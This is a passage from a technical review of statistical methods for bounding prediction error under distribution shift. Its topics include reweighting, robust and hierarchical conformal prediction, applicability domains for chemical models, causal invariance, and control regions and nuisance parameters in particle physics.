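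However, the method does widen its intervals when data are lacking. If the new input's own weight is more than 10% of the total, the threshold for 90% coverage is infinite, so the interval contains every possible outcome. At m = 3, this happens for roughly a fifth of target inputs.

Small shifts in many variables can reduce the effective number of cases as much as a large shift in one. If 36 independent variables each shift by 0.5, the sum of their squared shifts is 9, so the effective number of cases is the same as for one variable that shifts by 3. Images have thousands of pixels, which is one reason weighting is hard to use on them.

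Reweighting cannot help with inputs outside the source support. The photographer has no pictures of zebras, and she would not learn how the model handles them by counting each elephant ten times. An estimated density ratio can hide such a gap. In about 2% of cases in the wing-section experiment, one of the classifiers assigned a probability of 1 to the input coming from the target, which implies an infinite weight. Tibshirani and colleagues capped the classifier's probabilities at 99% to avoid numerical problems. The cap was harmless because they had drawn both samples from the same data, but if there were a real gap, it would hide the warning by making the infinite weight look ordinary.

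### Correcting for new class frequencies

Under label shift, the user needs only one weight per class, so the number of input variables matters much less. An epidemic can cause label shift, since a larger share of tested patients have the disease but its symptoms stay the same.

The user can estimate the new class frequencies by comparing a classifier's predictions in the two domains. Suppose it flags 90% of simulated signal events, 10% of simulated background events and 14% of real events. If s is the share of signal among the real events, then 0.9s + 0.1(1 − s) = 0.14, so s = 5%. By Bayes' rule, an event with a 99% probability of being signal in the evenly mixed simulation has an 84% probability in the real data.

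*Non-asymptotic analysis of label shift quantification* (Lecestre, 2026) studies a maximum likelihood version, which chooses the class frequencies that make the target inputs most probable. The frequencies are identifiable only if the classes' input distributions are linearly independent, so, for example, no class may have the same input distribution as another class or a mixture of others.

Lecestre also proves that if a small share of the target inputs comes from none of the known classes, the error depends on the size of that share, not on what those inputs look like. But a small error can still matter when a class is rare. With the simpler method above, a detector fault that adds 2% of spurious events, all flagged as signal, raises the estimated share of signal from 5% to 7.2%. If the true share is 0.1%, the same fault raises the estimate to 2.3%.

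The same weights work in conformal prediction. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) credits that version to Podkopaev and Ramdas. A user who sets a separate threshold for each class doesn't need the weights, because label shift doesn't change the distribution of scores within each class.

Correcting for the wrong kind of shift can make the probabilities worse, and the data may fit either covariate shift or label shift, as in the earlier example with two classes on a line.

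### Guarding against a stated amount of shift

A user who can't say what kind of shift to expect may still be willing to assume a limit on its size. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any one event. Coverage is the probability that the prediction set contains the true outcome, so if the distance between the source and target distributions of (x, y) is at most ε, coverage falls by at most ε.

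To guarantee 90% coverage with ε = 0.05, the user aims for 95% on the source. With 99 held-back cases, the threshold is then the 95th smallest score instead of the 90th. If ε is 0.1 or more, the user would have to cover 100% of source cases, and without further assumptions only the set of all outcomes guarantees that.

Total variation is this demanding because it allows the whole shift to consist of errors that the source never produces. Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Validation*, use measures such as the KL divergence, which is infinite for a shift of that kind. They show that the worst case over all shifts within a given radius is still an ordinary threshold on the source scores, but at a higher level. To guarantee 90% coverage within a radius of r nats, the required source coverage β satisfies

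0.9 ln(0.9/β) + 0.1 ln(0.1/(1 − β)) = r.

The table gives the solution for several radii, along with the half-width of the interval if source errors are normal with standard deviation 1.

| Radius in nats | Source coverage needed | Half-width |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 1.64 |
| 0.01 | 93.7% | 1.86 |
| 0.1 | 98.3% | 2.40 |
| 0.5 | 99.97% | 3.65 |
| 5 | All but about one case in 10²³ | 10.1 |

The required level rises so quickly that there are soon too few held-back cases to determine the threshold. At 0.5 nats, only about one source case in 3,800 may fall outside the interval, and at 5 nats no realistic sample would be large enough.

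Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, use total variation differently. They give each held-back case a weight between 0 and 1, fixed in advance, and show that the loss of coverage is at most a weighted average of how far each case's distribution is from that of the new case. Suppose there are 100 old cases at a distance of 0.2 and 100 recent ones at 0, all independent. With a target of 90% and equal weights, the bound guarantees 72% coverage. Reducing the weight of the old cases to 0.1 raises the guarantee to 87%.

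On Australian electricity data that changed over time, the coverage of ordinary conformal intervals fell far below 90% for a long stretch, while that of weighted intervals stayed close to 90%. Weighting helps only when some labelled cases are closer to the target than others, so it would not help the physicist, whose labelled collisions all come from the same simulation.

### Where does the radius come from?

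The KL radius has to allow for the whole shift, including Δ_shift. In the normal-distribution example with m = 1, the user can't determine from unlabelled data whether the total is 0.5 nats (c = 0) or 5 nats (c = 3).

If c = 0, an interval with a half-width of 1.64 is enough, and a radius of 0.5 nats more than doubles it for no benefit. If c = 3, the interval for 0.5 nats covers only 74% of cases. A half-width of 4.28 would restore 90% coverage, but the interval for 5 nats is more than twice as wide as that, because it guards against every shift of that size, not just the one that occurred. So the guarantee still requires the user to supply a limit on Δ_shift.

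Cauchois and colleagues suggest choosing the radius from variation within the source. In one version, they look for large groups of similar held-back inputs, each containing, say, a third of the data, on which coverage is low. They then pick the smallest radius that restores coverage for nearly all such groups. This is sensible if the target resembles a difficult part of the source. But we can learn little about how a simulation differs from the real detector by comparing simulated collisions with each other. Cauchois and colleagues call their approach heuristic and say the right level of robustness is perhaps the most glaring open question.

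Robust conformal sets did help on re-collected photographs. Ordinary conformal sets covered 88% of CIFAR-10 images instead of 95%, and 80% of ImageNet images instead of 90%. The robust sets covered more under all three strategies for choosing the radius and were not much larger. These shifts are fairly mild, however, because the people who collected the new images followed the original procedures closely.

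In another experiment, Cauchois and colleagues applied artificial shifts to nine regression datasets and set the radius to 0.01, this time measured by chi-squared divergence. Average coverage stayed above the target on five datasets where ordinary intervals had fallen short, even though the measured shifts there ranged from 0.02 to 3.65. A shift larger than the radius doesn't always push coverage below the target, because the guarantee is for the worst case.

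Real shifts can also be too large for this kind of protection. In Han and colleagues' 2026 test with a different sensor, coverage fell from an intended 90% to about 50%. That drop implies a total variation distance of at least 0.4, so a guarantee based on that distance would have required prediction sets that contain every label. It also implies a KL divergence of at least 0.51 nats, and a guarantee based on that divergence would have required a source coverage of about 99.97%. Han and colleagues could measure the drop only because they had labels from the new sensor. Someone choosing a radius before collecting such labels would need another basis, such as the size of earlier shifts.

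## Can past shifts tell us how large the next one will be?

A hospital group that has used one model at several sites, and has labels from each, can measure how much the model's error varied between sites. If the next site resembles a random draw from the same population of sites, that variation shows how large a typical shift is. The group doesn't need to know whether the inputs or p(y|x) changed, because errors measured on labelled data reflect both.

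We have good reason to expect shifts in clinical work to vary in size, because patients and measurement procedures differ between places and change over time. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) argue in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* that one successful test at an outside hospital isn't enough to show that a model works where doctors intend to use it.

### Separating the domain effect from noise

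The usual model has two levels. The error rate e_j that the user observes in domain j is

e_j = μ + u_j + ε_j,

where μ is the average error over all domains, u_j is the effect of domain j, and ε_j is sampling noise. The domain effects have variance τ². With n_j labelled cases, the noise has a variance of about e_j(1 − e_j)/n_j. The variance of the observed rates is on average τ² plus the average noise variance, so the user estimates τ² by subtracting the noise variance from the observed variance.

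In an invented example, a model has error rates of 8%, 10%, 11%, 15% and 16% at five hospitals, each with 400 labelled patients. The mean is 12% and the variance is 11.5 squared percentage points. Sampling noise accounts for about 2.6 of that, so the variance between hospitals, τ², is about 8.9 and τ is about 3 percentage points.

The error rate at a sixth hospital is uncertain because that hospital has its own effect, with variance 8.9, and because five hospitals give only a rough estimate of μ, with variance 11.5/5 = 2.3. The table gives 95% intervals for this error rate, using a t distribution. The second and third rows assume that the mean and τ² stay the same.

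| Data | Interval for the next hospital |
|---|---|
| 5 hospitals, 400 patients each | 2.7% to 21.3% |
| 5 hospitals, 40,000 patients each | 2.9% to 21.1% |
| 50 hospitals, 400 patients each | 5.9% to 18.1% |

Data from a hundred times as many patients per hospital would hardly narrow the interval, because extra patients only reduce sampling noise. They make the estimated differences among the five hospitals more precise, but the sixth hospital has its own effect, which their data don't measure. Even with data from an unlimited number of other hospitals, the interval would run from about 6% to 18%.

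Pooling the 2,000 patients and ignoring which hospital treated them gives an interval of 10.6% to 13.4%. The observed rates at four of the five hospitals fall outside it. Five hospitals are also too few to estimate τ precisely. If the rates are normally distributed, the data are compatible with any τ from about 1.2 to 9.6 points.

In reviews of clinical models, the interval for a new setting can be much wider than the interval for the average. *AI-Based Sepsis Prediction in Hospitalized Adults* combines 34 reports and gives an average AUROC of 0.913. The 95% interval for the average is 0.887 to 0.933, but the interval for a new setting is 0.660 to 0.983. For long-term opioid use after surgery, *Risk prediction models for prolonged postoperative opioid use* gives 0.751 to 0.832 for the average and 0.512 to 0.934 for a new setting, where an AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance. These reviews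 mix different models, so the intervals for a new setting are probably wider than they would be for one model.

Van Leeuwen, Steyerberg and colleagues also found large differences between validations of the same clinical model in *Empirical Evidence That There Is No Such Thing As A Validated Prediction Model* (2024). They concluded that existing methods understate the uncertainty about a new setting. A Bayesian method that accounted for τ achieved close to its stated coverage.

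### A bound that counts domains instead of cases

*The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2022) gives a bound that doesn't require a normal distribution. It extends conformal prediction by assuming that whole domains, rather than single cases, are exchangeable.

Suppose someone has tested a fixed model in nine domains. If a tenth domain is exchangeable with them, each of the ten is equally likely to have the highest error. The tenth therefore has at most a 10% chance of exceeding the previous maximum, so the highest past error is a 90% upper bound. With n past domains, the bound holds with a probability of at least n/(n + 1), so a 95% bound requires 19 domains and a 99% bound requires 99. With the five invented hospitals, we can only say that the sixth has at least a 5/6 (83%) chance of an observed error of at most 16%.

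The number of cases per domain isn't in this formula. It matters only because small samples make the observed errors noisier, which tends to raise the maximum. If the user also has to train the model on one of the n domains, chosen at random, the guarantee falls to (n − 1)/(n + 1), so a 90% bound requires 19 domains and a 95% bound requires 39.

Hierarchical conformal prediction applies the same idea to prediction sets for single cases. Lee, Barber and Willett (2023) introduced it in *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data*, and Mallick, Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues (2026) describe the procedure in *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction*. The user trains the model on some groups and computes error scores in K others. Each of the K groups gets a weight of 1/(K + 1), divided equally among its cases, so a hospital with 10,000 patients counts as much as one with 50. The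 remaining 1/(K + 1) goes to an infinite score, which stands for the new group.

For 90% coverage with K past groups, the threshold must cover a share 0.9(K + 1)/K of the weighted past scores. This share is 90.9% with 99 groups, 94.7% with 19 and 100% with nine. With eight or fewer, the share would exceed 100%, so the prediction set contains every possible outcome. The guarantee is an average over possible new groups, so coverage at a particular hospital can be well below 90%.

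Mallick and colleagues extend the method to users who have a few labels from the new group. They set the new group's total size equal to that of a randomly chosen past group, which they then leave out. They use half of the new labels to adapt the predictions to the new group and the rest to compute additional calibration scores. With ten past hospitals of 25 patients each and 20 labelled patients from the new one, the weight on the infinite score falls from 9.1% to 3.3%. The method still assumes that the new group is exchangeable with the old ones, and that a group's size is unrelated to how its outcomes behave.

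### Does the visible shift predict the invisible one?

Many users have labels from only one earlier domain. In *Beyond Reweighting*, Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024) tested whether the change in inputs, which a user can measure without target labels, predicts the size of the change in the outcomes given those inputs. They used two projects in which many laboratories repeated the same social science experiments, with 680 studies of 25 hypotheses at 65 sites. For each pair of sites, they predicted the effect measured at one site using all the data from the other site but only the participants' characteristics, such as age, gender and political ideology, from the site itself.

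Intervals that assumed no shift contained the measured effect less than the intended 95% of the time. Correcting for covariate shift didn't fix this, and sometimes lowered coverage further because the corrected intervals were too narrow for the uncertainty that remained. So people with the same recorded characteristics responded differently at different sites, even though the laboratories had tried to follow the same procedure.

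Jin and colleagues then compared standardised measures of the two shifts. For covariate shift, they divided the change in each characteristic's mean by its standard deviation in the source, and took the root mean square. For conditional shift, they took the difference that remained after correcting for the characteristics, and divided it by the standard deviation of the part of the outcome that the characteristics don't explain. The conditional shift was smaller for most pairs of sites.

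This suggests an interval of the corrected estimate plus or minus the covariate shift times the unexplained standard deviation. Suppose a study measures an average rating, and three characteristics differ between the sites by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 standard deviations. The covariate shift is then 0.22. If the unexplained standard deviation is 2 points, the interval extends 0.43 points either way.

These intervals reached 95% coverage for most hypotheses. Intervals that guarded against every shift within a KL radius also reached 95%, but they were much wider, even though Jin and colleagues had fitted the radius to the actual shifts. When data on other hypotheses from the same sites were available, Jin and colleagues estimated the usual ratio of conditional to covariate shift from them. Coverage was then close to 95%, and the intervals were nearly as narrow as those based on the true ratios.

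### The random-shift model

Jin and colleagues explain the pattern with a model that Jeong and Rothenhäusler (2022) proposed in *Calibrated inference*. It divides the population into many small groups of equal size and multiplies the size of each by an independent random factor. Let ψ be any variable, X the observed characteristics and U the unobserved ones. The difference between the sample means of ψ at two sites, with n_P and n_Q participants, then has variance

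(1/n_P + 1/n_Q) Var(ψ) + δ² Var(E[ψ|X, U]).

The first term is ordinary sampling noise. The second, like τ², doesn't shrink with more participants. But δ, the strength of the random changes, is the same for every variable, so a user can estimate it from the observed characteristics and apply it to outcomes they haven't seen. According to *Distributionally robust and generalizable inference* (2022), known facts about the target population can also be used to estimate δ. For example, the user could compare sample averages with census figures.

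The theory guarantees less coverage than the experiments suggest. With many uncorrelated characteristics, the ratio of conditional to covariate shift is approximately normal with mean 0 and a standard deviation of at most 1, so it stays between −1 and 1 at least 68% of the time, not 95%. The higher coverage was found in these two projects and may not hold elsewhere.

The method also works only if the same random process changes both what the user can see and what they can't. In the earlier normal-distribution example, the change in x gave no information about c, and the random-shift model connects the two by assumption. In occupation coding, two institutes could receive the same mix of job descriptions and still code many of them differently. The covariate shift would then be close to zero, so the method would give an incorrect interval with almost no width.

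Jin and colleagues limit their claims to settings like replication projects, where researchers try to keep everything the same but many small things still differ. They say their model may not apply when, for example, a study of university students is followed by one of middle-aged people. *Augmented Inverse Hybrid Weighting* (2026) allows for such a case by multiplying a fixed density ratio, which represents the systematic change, by a random factor. *Out-of-distribution generalization under random, dense distributional shifts* (2024) provides diagnostic plots that users can check before relying on the model. All this work concerns averages such as treatment effects, and a machine-learning model's error on single cases may behave differently.

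### Calibration in every training domain

Developers can also use past domains to choose a model that is less sensitive to the next shift. *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization* (2021) proposes requiring a classifier to be calibrated in each training domain, not just on the pooled data.

Suppose a shortcut points to the right class in 90% of cases in one domain and 70% in another, and the domains are equally large. A classifier that relies on the shortcut and always assigns its prediction a probability of 80% is calibrated on the pooled data, but it is underconfident in the first domain and overconfident in the second. Requiring calibration in each domain rules this classifier out, because no single probability is right in both. A classifier that uses a feature with 80% reliability in both domains meets the requirement. If the shortcut is right only 20% of the time in a third domain,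 rejecting the first classifier has spared the developer a large error.

The paper proves that, for linear models with unlimited data, calibration on multiple domains removes spurious correlations. In its experiments, training for calibration in several domains also significantly improved performance in unseen ones. The paper presents the theorem as motivation, not a full justification, because real models are rarely linear and real data are limited. Calibration across the training domains also can't expose a shortcut that is equally reliable in all of them.

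Data from several domains can also improve recalibration. In the earlier example, the right temperature depended on the share of photographs that were blurred, so a developer with labels from two domains with different shares would notice that no single temperature fits both. Separate probabilities for clear and blurred photographs would fit both domains and any other mixture of the two kinds. *Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling* (2022) similarly gives a bound implying that good calibration in every training domain is likely to carry over to a new domain that resembles a mixture of them.

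### When the next domain is of a new kind

The next domain may not resemble the earlier ones. *Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts* describes a large American online retailer that used a model to predict which customers would leave. A few months later, the company found that the model did much worse on customers gained after a marketing campaign, which had changed the customer mix. Differences between ordinary months before the campaign could not have shown how large that change would be.

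Andrews and colleagues' data contain a clearer example, with enough domains to satisfy the formula. They predicted the guaranteed amount people would accept instead of playing a lottery with two possible prizes. The domains were 44 groups of participants from 14 papers. When trained and tested on the same group, two flexible machine-learning methods predicted better than two economic models of risk-taking in 38 of the 44 groups. When Andrews and colleagues trained on one group and tested on another, the upper ends of the error intervals were about twice as high for the flexible methods as for the economic models.

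Thirty of the groups came from one paper that compared countries, and almost all of them saw the same 27 lotteries. Among these 30 groups, all the methods had indistinguishable error intervals. A researcher with only this paper would have had more than the 19 domains needed for a 95% bound, and could have given a sound forecast for another country with the same lotteries. But they would have had no warning of how badly the flexible methods could do on new lotteries.

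Andrews and colleagues explain the difference with an example. A participant values a 50% chance of $10 at $3. A decision tree trained on this one case predicts $3 for every lottery. An economic model fitted to the same case predicts about $10.80 for a lottery with a 10% chance of $20 and a 90% chance of $10. If the participant values that lottery at $11, the economic model is off by about 20 cents and the tree by $8.

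The number of domains therefore depends on what the user wants to predict. The 30 groups count as 30 domains if the target is another country in the same study, but as only one if it is another study with its own lotteries. Treating each of the 14 papers as a domain and training on one of them gives a guarantee of at most 13/15, or 87%.

Andrews and colleagues also allow the next domain to come from a somewhat different population. If each kind of domain is at most Γ times and at least 1/Γ times as common in the new population as in the past one, the guarantee for a fixed model is n/(n + Γ²). With Γ = 2, the guarantee from 19 domains falls from 95% to 83%, and it takes 76 domains to restore 95%. If the past population could not have produced the new kind of domain at all, no finite Γ is large enough, and there is no guarantee.

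Past domains can also be unrepresentative because of how they were selected. Andrews and colleagues cite Allcott's 2015 finding that the choice of sites in the Opower energy conservation experiments depended on characteristics correlated with the size of the effect. The spread among such sites can look regular, so a user has to find out how they came to take part before treating the next site as another random draw.

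## What can domain knowledge supply that data cannot?

Much of what a user needs to know about a shift isn't in the data. For example, you can't tell from a site's error rates how it came to take part in a study. Source data and unlabelled target inputs leave many target conditionals p̃(y|x) possible, and domain knowledge helps by ruling some of them out.

In the earlier example with three regions of collisions, safe prediction sets needed at least 1.2 labels on average because region A could be all signal or all background. If theory implies that A is signal, 0.9 labels are enough. But if the theory is wrong and A is background, the smaller sets cover only 45% of the background instead of 90%.

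### Declaring a scope in advance

Regulators sometimes use a model's prediction of a chemical's toxicity when they have no laboratory test. Such models, called quantitative structure–activity relationships (QSARs), use descriptors, which are numbers such as molecular weight that summarise a chemical's structure. Member countries of the OECD (the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development) agreed in 2004 that a QSAR for regulatory use should come with a defined outcome, an unambiguous algorithm, measures of performance, a mechanistic interpretation if possible, and a defined domain of applicability (*Principles for the Validation, for Regulatory Purposes, of (Quantitative) Structure-Activity Relationship Models*).

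Guidance from the OECD (2007) describes a model's domain as the range of chemical structures and responses in which the model predicts with a given reliability. Its example is a model that predicts the narcotic effect of alcohols from molecular weight, using data on ethanol, propanol, butanol, hexanol and heptanol. Pentanol is inside the domain because it belongs to the same series and its weight lies between those of butanol and hexanol. Methanol and octanol are outside because methanol is lighter than any alcohol in the data and octanol is heavier.

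With several descriptors, the simplest domain is a box defined by the range of each one, but parts of the box may contain no training chemicals. The smallest convex region around the training chemicals is tighter and can still have holes. Density estimates can find the holes. A common alternative is the leverage,

h = xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x,

where x lists the new chemical's descriptors after an initial 1, and X has one such row for each training chemical. Leverage measures distance from the centre of the training data. The usual warning level is 3p/n, where p is the number of descriptors plus one and n is the number of training chemicals.

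For a straight-line model, leverage is the quantity under the square root in the earlier formula for the line fitted to a sine. With 100 data points and one input, the warning level is 0.06, and the leverage exceeds it from about x = 0.57 upwards. At x = 3 the leverage is 3.6, 60 times the warning level, so it flags the point where the line was off by 2.75 with a standard deviation of only 0.019.

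All these calculations use only inputs, so they have the same weakness as other OOD detectors. Chemists use domain knowledge when they also consider how a chemical acts. Adding a halogen atom to a plain hydrocarbon chain doesn't change how the chemical harms fish. But if the chain belongs to an ester and the halogen is next to its carbonyl group, the molecule reacts with large molecules in the body and becomes far more toxic. A chemist who knows this can exclude such esters even if their leverage is small.

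Knowing the mechanism can also extend a model's domain. Phenols and anilines are different classes of chemicals, but they harm fish in the same way, so one model can cover both. Grouping them would be a mistake in a model that predicts mutations, because aromatic amines such as anilines often cause mutations and phenols don't.

### Do errors rise outside the declared domain?

*A General Approach for Determining Applicability Domain of Machine Learning Models* (Schultz, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested a density-based domain on four materials datasets and one synthetic dataset, using four types of model. It counted a prediction as in-domain if the model did better than predicting the average outcome. When predictions were grouped by their distance from the training data, distance perfectly separated good groups from bad ones in 16 of the 20 combinations of dataset and model. For single predictions,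 the area under the precision–recall curve ranged from 0.61 to 0.98, where 1 is perfect and a random ranking would score between 0.43 and 0.75. In the weakest case, the score was only 0.08 above chance.

That supports using distance to decide which kinds of material a model can handle, but it gives much less support for using distance to decide whether to trust a single prediction. Beating the average is also a low standard, and a user who needs small errors would have to define a narrower domain.

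Klingspohn, Mathea and colleagues (2017), in *Efficiency of different measures for defining the applicability domain of classification models*, compared distance from the training data with the classifier's own confidence on ten chemical datasets. For all six types of classifier, every distance measure ranked below every confidence measure on average. They explain that an unusual compound can lie well on the correct side of the boundary between classes, and distance alone can't distinguish it from one on the wrong side. But they mostly divided each dataset at random, so the test compounds came from the same distribution as the training compounds. Confidence may lose this advantage under a real shift, since it can rise far from the training data.

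Published applications often report higher errors outside the domain, but some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. In a typical comparison, *Predicting Blood–Brain Barrier Permeability from Experimental Data* reports a root-mean-square error of 0.435 for 199 compounds inside the domain and 0.960 for 13 outside. However, four of the 13 were classed as outside only because their errors were so large. If the standard deviation used to flag them was close to the overall error of 0.48, these four account for most of the squared error among the 13, and the other nine have a root-mean-square error of at most 0.63. Users also can't apply the error criterion to a new compound, because it requires the measured value.

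*Odor-Sight*, a model of how smell receptors respond to chemicals, had an error rate of 9.2% inside its domain and 15% (six of 40 compounds) outside it. If the true rate outside were also 9.2%, six or more errors would still occur about 16% of the time. *LogPpred*, which predicts how a compound divides between oil and water, tried several definitions of the domain and gave priority to those with higher errors outside it. A gap found this way needs to be checked on compounds that were not used in the search.

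### Scopes that include more than the inputs

Developers of automated vehicles declare an operational design domain, the conditions under which they designed the system to drive. These can include road types, speeds, weather, times of day and geographical areas. Unlike most applicability domains, an operational design domain doesn't have to be defined by the model's inputs or the distribution of its training data.

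Restricting a model to a declared area of use can exclude some concept shifts. If another country gives a familiar road marking a different meaning, the camera images may look the same as at home, but the vehicle's location shows that it is outside the declared area. An occupation-coding model could similarly be restricted to one institute's rules.

*Uncertainty in Machine Learning Applications* (Kläs and Vollmer, 2018) separates uncertainty by three sources, which are the model's fit, the quality of the input data, and scope compliance, meaning whether the model is being used in the setting it was tested for. Suppose a model errs in 1% of cases within its scope, and there is a 5% chance that the current case is outside it. Since the error rate outside is unknown, the overall error rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 6%. Better monitoring of the scope can narrow that range much more than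 further testing inside it.

A model with a narrower scope answers fewer questions. The OECD guidance describes a procedure with four checks: the range of the descriptors, similarity to chemicals that the model predicted correctly, the expected reactive groups, and possible changes to the chemical in the body. Predictions are more reliable for chemicals that pass all four checks, but the model then covers fewer chemicals.

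### Limiting how fast the truth can change

A declared scope gives a yes or no, but a user may want to know how large the error could be just outside the data. One way to find out is to assume that the true relation can't change faster than some slope L. Write m(x) for the model and f(x) for the true value. If the nearest source input is at distance r and the model's error there is at most e, then

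|f(x) − m(x)| ≤ e + (L + L_m) × r,

where L_m is the steepest slope of the model. The two slopes add up because the truth could move in one direction while the model moves in the other.

For the line fitted to a sine, L_m is 0.963, and e is 0.007 at the edge of the data, x = 0.5. The slope of a sine never exceeds 1, so L = 1. The point x = 3 is 2.5 from that edge, so the bound there is 0.007 + 1.963 × 2.5, or 4.91. The actual error is 2.75, so the bound is correct but not tight.

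The same formula gives a domain of validity. If the user can tolerate an error of 0.5, the bound guarantees that the line is accurate enough up to x = 0.75. The line actually stays within 0.5 of the sine until about x = 1.55, but showing this requires knowing more about the sine than its steepest slope.

The source data can't determine L outside the region they cover. Between 0 and 0.5, the slope of the sine ranges from 0.88 to 1. A curve that follows the sine up to 0.5 and then falls with a slope of −3 would fit the source data equally well. At x = 3, that curve would be at −7.02, and the line's error would be 9.91, about twice the bound. Source data can show that an assumed L is too small if the relation is steeper than L somewhere in the source, but they can't show that L is large enough elsewhere. The length-scale of a Gaussian process is a similar but less strict assumption.

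Physical knowledge can justify a limit, for example when a conservation law restricts how fast a quantity can change. Chemistry is less suited to simple limits. The OECD guidance discusses a series of related aldehydes whose toxicity follows how readily each one dissolves in fat, but acrolein, the first member, is considerably more toxic than this relation predicts. In another series, the mechanism changes once the molecules have more than ten carbon atoms. A slope fitted to the other members of each series would be wrong for acrolein and for these larger molecules.

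The choice of distance is also an assumption. Two esters that differ only in the position of a halogen are close together if the descriptors just count atoms, but far apart if one descriptor marks reactive groups. A slope limit that fails with atom counts alone may hold once that descriptor is included.

The bound also assumes that the source relation still holds at the source inputs. Smoothness doesn't guarantee this, because a smooth relation can shift as a whole. If the true value may have changed by up to c at those inputs, the user has to add c to the bound.

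### Mechanisms that carry over

A causal diagram can help with concept shift because it represents what might have changed. It has an arrow from each cause to its direct effects, and each variable has a mechanism, which is its distribution given its direct causes. The user marks the mechanisms that may differ between source and target. A conditional p(y|x) carries over from source to target if, once x is known, knowing which of the two a case came from gives no further information about y. Standard rules for reading the diagram show which choices of x meet this condition.

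Suppose an exposure at work causes a disease, and the disease affects the result of a blood test. The target hospital uses a different test, so only the way the disease affects the result changes. The probability of disease given exposure carries over to the target hospital, but the probability of disease given both exposure and the test result doesn't.

Suppose 20% of exposed people have the disease in both hospitals. In the source, 90% of the sick and 10% of the healthy test positive, so an exposed person with a positive test has a 69% probability of disease. If 40% of the healthy test positive in the target, that probability falls to 36%. A model that uses only exposure predicts a 20% probability for every exposed person in both hospitals, which is correct but not very informative. The table compares the two models by their Brier scores (lower is better) for exposed people.

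| Healthy people who test positive in the target | Source model with exposure and test | Exposure only |
|---|---|---|
| 10%, as in the source | 0.075 | 0.160 |
| 20% | 0.113 | 0.160 |
| 40% | 0.190 | 0.160 |

The model that uses only the cause does better once the share exceeds about 32%, more than three times its source value. For smaller changes, including the outdated test result still improves predictions. Which features to use therefore depends on how much their mechanisms will change, which the diagram alone does not show.

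Medical researchers disagree about which features to keep. The *Scoping review of methodology for aiding generalisability and transportability* (2024), which covers clinical prediction models, describes one approach that uses only causes of the outcome. Another keeps the Markov blanket, the set of variables that makes all others redundant for predicting the outcome. This set includes the outcome's direct effects, so it would include the blood test in the example.

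Some learning methods try to find invariant features automatically by comparing several training domains. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022) uses independences implied by a causal diagram to separate features that cause the outcome from features that result from it. On real datasets, it had higher accuracy in the worst domain than every method it was compared with, but its average accuracy was only competitive. This fits the example, in which dropping the unstable feature helped under the largest change and hurt otherwise.

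*Do Causal Predictors Generalize Better to New Domains?* (Nastl and Hardt, 2024) reports a larger test, in which causal features did worse. For 16 prediction tasks with tabular data on subjects such as health, employment and education, Nastl and Hardt compared models that used only features that plausibly influence the outcome with models that used all features. The models with all features were more accurate in new domains in every task, and moving to a new domain didn't reduce their accuracy by more than it reduced that of the causal models. The features that are consequences of the outcome evidently remained informative across those domains, so excluding them hurt accuracy more than it helped.

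These results are compatible with the theory, which implies that certain conditionals stay the same but not that they predict better. Still, the results are a good reason not to drop useful features just because they aren't causes. The case for dropping them is stronger when the user knows that a particular mechanism will change a lot, as with the new blood test.

Invariance also doesn't fill gaps in the data. *Why Domain Generalization Fail?* (2025) proves that a causal predictor is optimal only for values of the causal features within the training support. If nobody in the source had a high exposure, the diagram implies that the relation at high exposures is the same in the source and the target, but it doesn't specify that relation.

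### How physicists correct a simulation

Physicists can correct a simulation using a control region, which is a set of real collisions selected so that theory predicts almost all of them are a known background. The control region serves as a partial audit of the target, with labels that come from theory instead of a person.

Suppose the simulation predicts 1,000 background events in the control region and 50 in the region where the physicist is looking for a signal. The experiment records 1,200 events in the control region. The physicist then estimates 1,200 × 50/1,000 = 60 background events in the signal region. *Beyond Scale Variations* (2024) gives the general form,

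f = [g]_measured × [f/g]_theory,

where f is the quantity to predict and g a related one that physicists can measure.

This works if the simulation is too low by the same proportion in both regions, for the same reason. If the true background in the signal region is 40% higher than simulated instead of 20%, it is 70 events, and the estimate of 60 is still too low. Suppose theory predicts f and g, each with 10% uncertainty. If both uncertainties have the same cause and affect f and g in the same proportion, they cancel in the ratio. If their causes are unrelated, the ratio is uncertain by about 14%, which is worse than using the prediction of f directly.

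Physicists also measure correction factors for the detector. Some Z bosons decay into a pair of muons. If one particle is clearly a muon and the combined mass matches a Z boson, the other is almost certainly a muon too, so they can measure how often their software recognises it. If the software recognises 88% of these muons in real data and 92% in the simulation, they multiply the simulated count by 0.957. The factor may be wrong for muons in more crowded collisions, where recognising them is harder.

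For effects they can't measure so directly, physicists use nuisance parameters, which are unknown quantities that affect the result but aren't what they want to measure. For example, if the detector's energy scale might be off by 1%, they repeat the prediction with all energies 1% higher and then 1% lower. If the predicted background changes from 50 events to 54 and 46, the uncertainty from this source is about four events. They use a single parameter for an effect that influences several quantities, so that its uncertainty cancels where it should.

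Physicists use nuisance parameters to replace the unlimited set of possible target distributions with a family they can describe. Within that family, the shift is an ordinary unknown, and data from control regions can reduce the uncertainty about it. The model's error bar can then include this part of the domain shift, which it normally leaves out, but not any difference between simulation and reality that no parameter represents.

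### When two simulators agree

Some processes have no adequate theory from which to derive parameters. In fragmentation, for example, quarks and gluons turn into sprays of particles called jets. Physicists can't calculate this process from first principles, so simulators rely on approximate models. Pythia and Herwig use different types of model, and physicists often take the difference between their predictions as the uncertainty.

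Ghosh and Nachman (2021), in *A Cautionary Tale of Decorrelating Theory Uncertainties*, tested an attempt to reduce this uncertainty by training a classifier to ignore the difference. The classifier separates W boson jets from ordinary jets using seven properties of each jet. They first trained an ordinary classifier on Pythia jets. They then trained a second one with an adversary, a network trained to predict from the classifier's output whether a jet came from Pythia or Herwig. Training penalised the second classifier whenever the adversary succeeded.

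Ghosh and Nachman compared the simulators at a threshold that keeps 10% of W jets. Adversarial training reduced the difference in background rejection between Pythia and Herwig from about 40% to about 20%, so a physicist with only these two simulators would have reported about half as much uncertainty. But they also had jets from a third simulator, Sherpa, which they hadn't used in training. The difference between Sherpa and Pythia was nearly the same with or without adversarial training. The adversarial classifier was also worse at separating W jets from background.

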